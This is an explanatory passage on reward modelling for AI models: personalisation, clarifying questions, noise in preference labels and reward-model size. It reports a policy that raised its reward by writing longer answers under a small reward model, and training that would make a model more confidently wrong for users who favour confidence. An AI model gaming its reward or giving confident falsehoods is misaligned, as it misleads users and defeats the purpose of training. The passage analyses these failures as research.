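If preferences depend on missing facts, developers should record those facts with each comparison and have the assistant use them or ask for them. Suppose 65 percent of shoppers want the short necklace answer and the rest want the long one. Always giving the short answer satisfies only the first group, while a clarifying question could satisfy everyone. The question is worth asking if the trouble of answering it is less than 35 percent of the value of getting the right answer. If shoppers have no preference about length, the question wastes their time.

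Ma and colleagues report that a reward model's accuracy on their personalised test pairs predicts the quality of the resulting policy better than its accuracy on other benchmarks does. This supports giving reward models information about the user during testing if the policy will have it too, although the preferences in those pairs were generated, not collected from users.

A developer who personalises too readily will mistake random choices for preferences. Suppose a user has no preference about length and picks at random in five comparisons. The chance that at least four picks favour the same length, which would look like a strong preference, is 37.5 percent. With 20 comparisons, the chance that at least 16 favour the same length is about 1 percent. Users who don't care about length are barely affected by such a mistake, but the system may collect personal information for no benefit, and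 people in the memory study often preferred answers that didn't use it.

Stable errors are more dangerous. If a user regularly prefers confident answers to correct ones, personalised training would give that user confident falsehoods more often, and the reward model would predict the user's choices more accurately.

### Better reward models, and better copies of a bias

If the reward model misses what the text contains, the remedy is a stronger base model, training pairs closer to the policy's own responses, or training on the reasons for people's choices. A larger reward model can also have fewer errors for the policy to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes by training the same policy with each. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter model, its answer length was much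 more stable, and it did better on a benchmark of difficult user requests, even when the scoring corrected for style. Its score on a mathematics competition was also about 3 percent higher.

This remedy is wasteful if the labels are unpredictable, since a larger model can only memorise the noise, and harmful if they are predictable but biased. For the annotators who weigh confidence and correctness equally, a reward model that predicts their judgements with 80 percent accuracy would raise each quality by 1.01 standard deviations when it picks the best of 16 responses. At 100 percent accuracy, each gain would be 1.25 standard deviations, so the policy would become more correct and more overconfident at the same rate.
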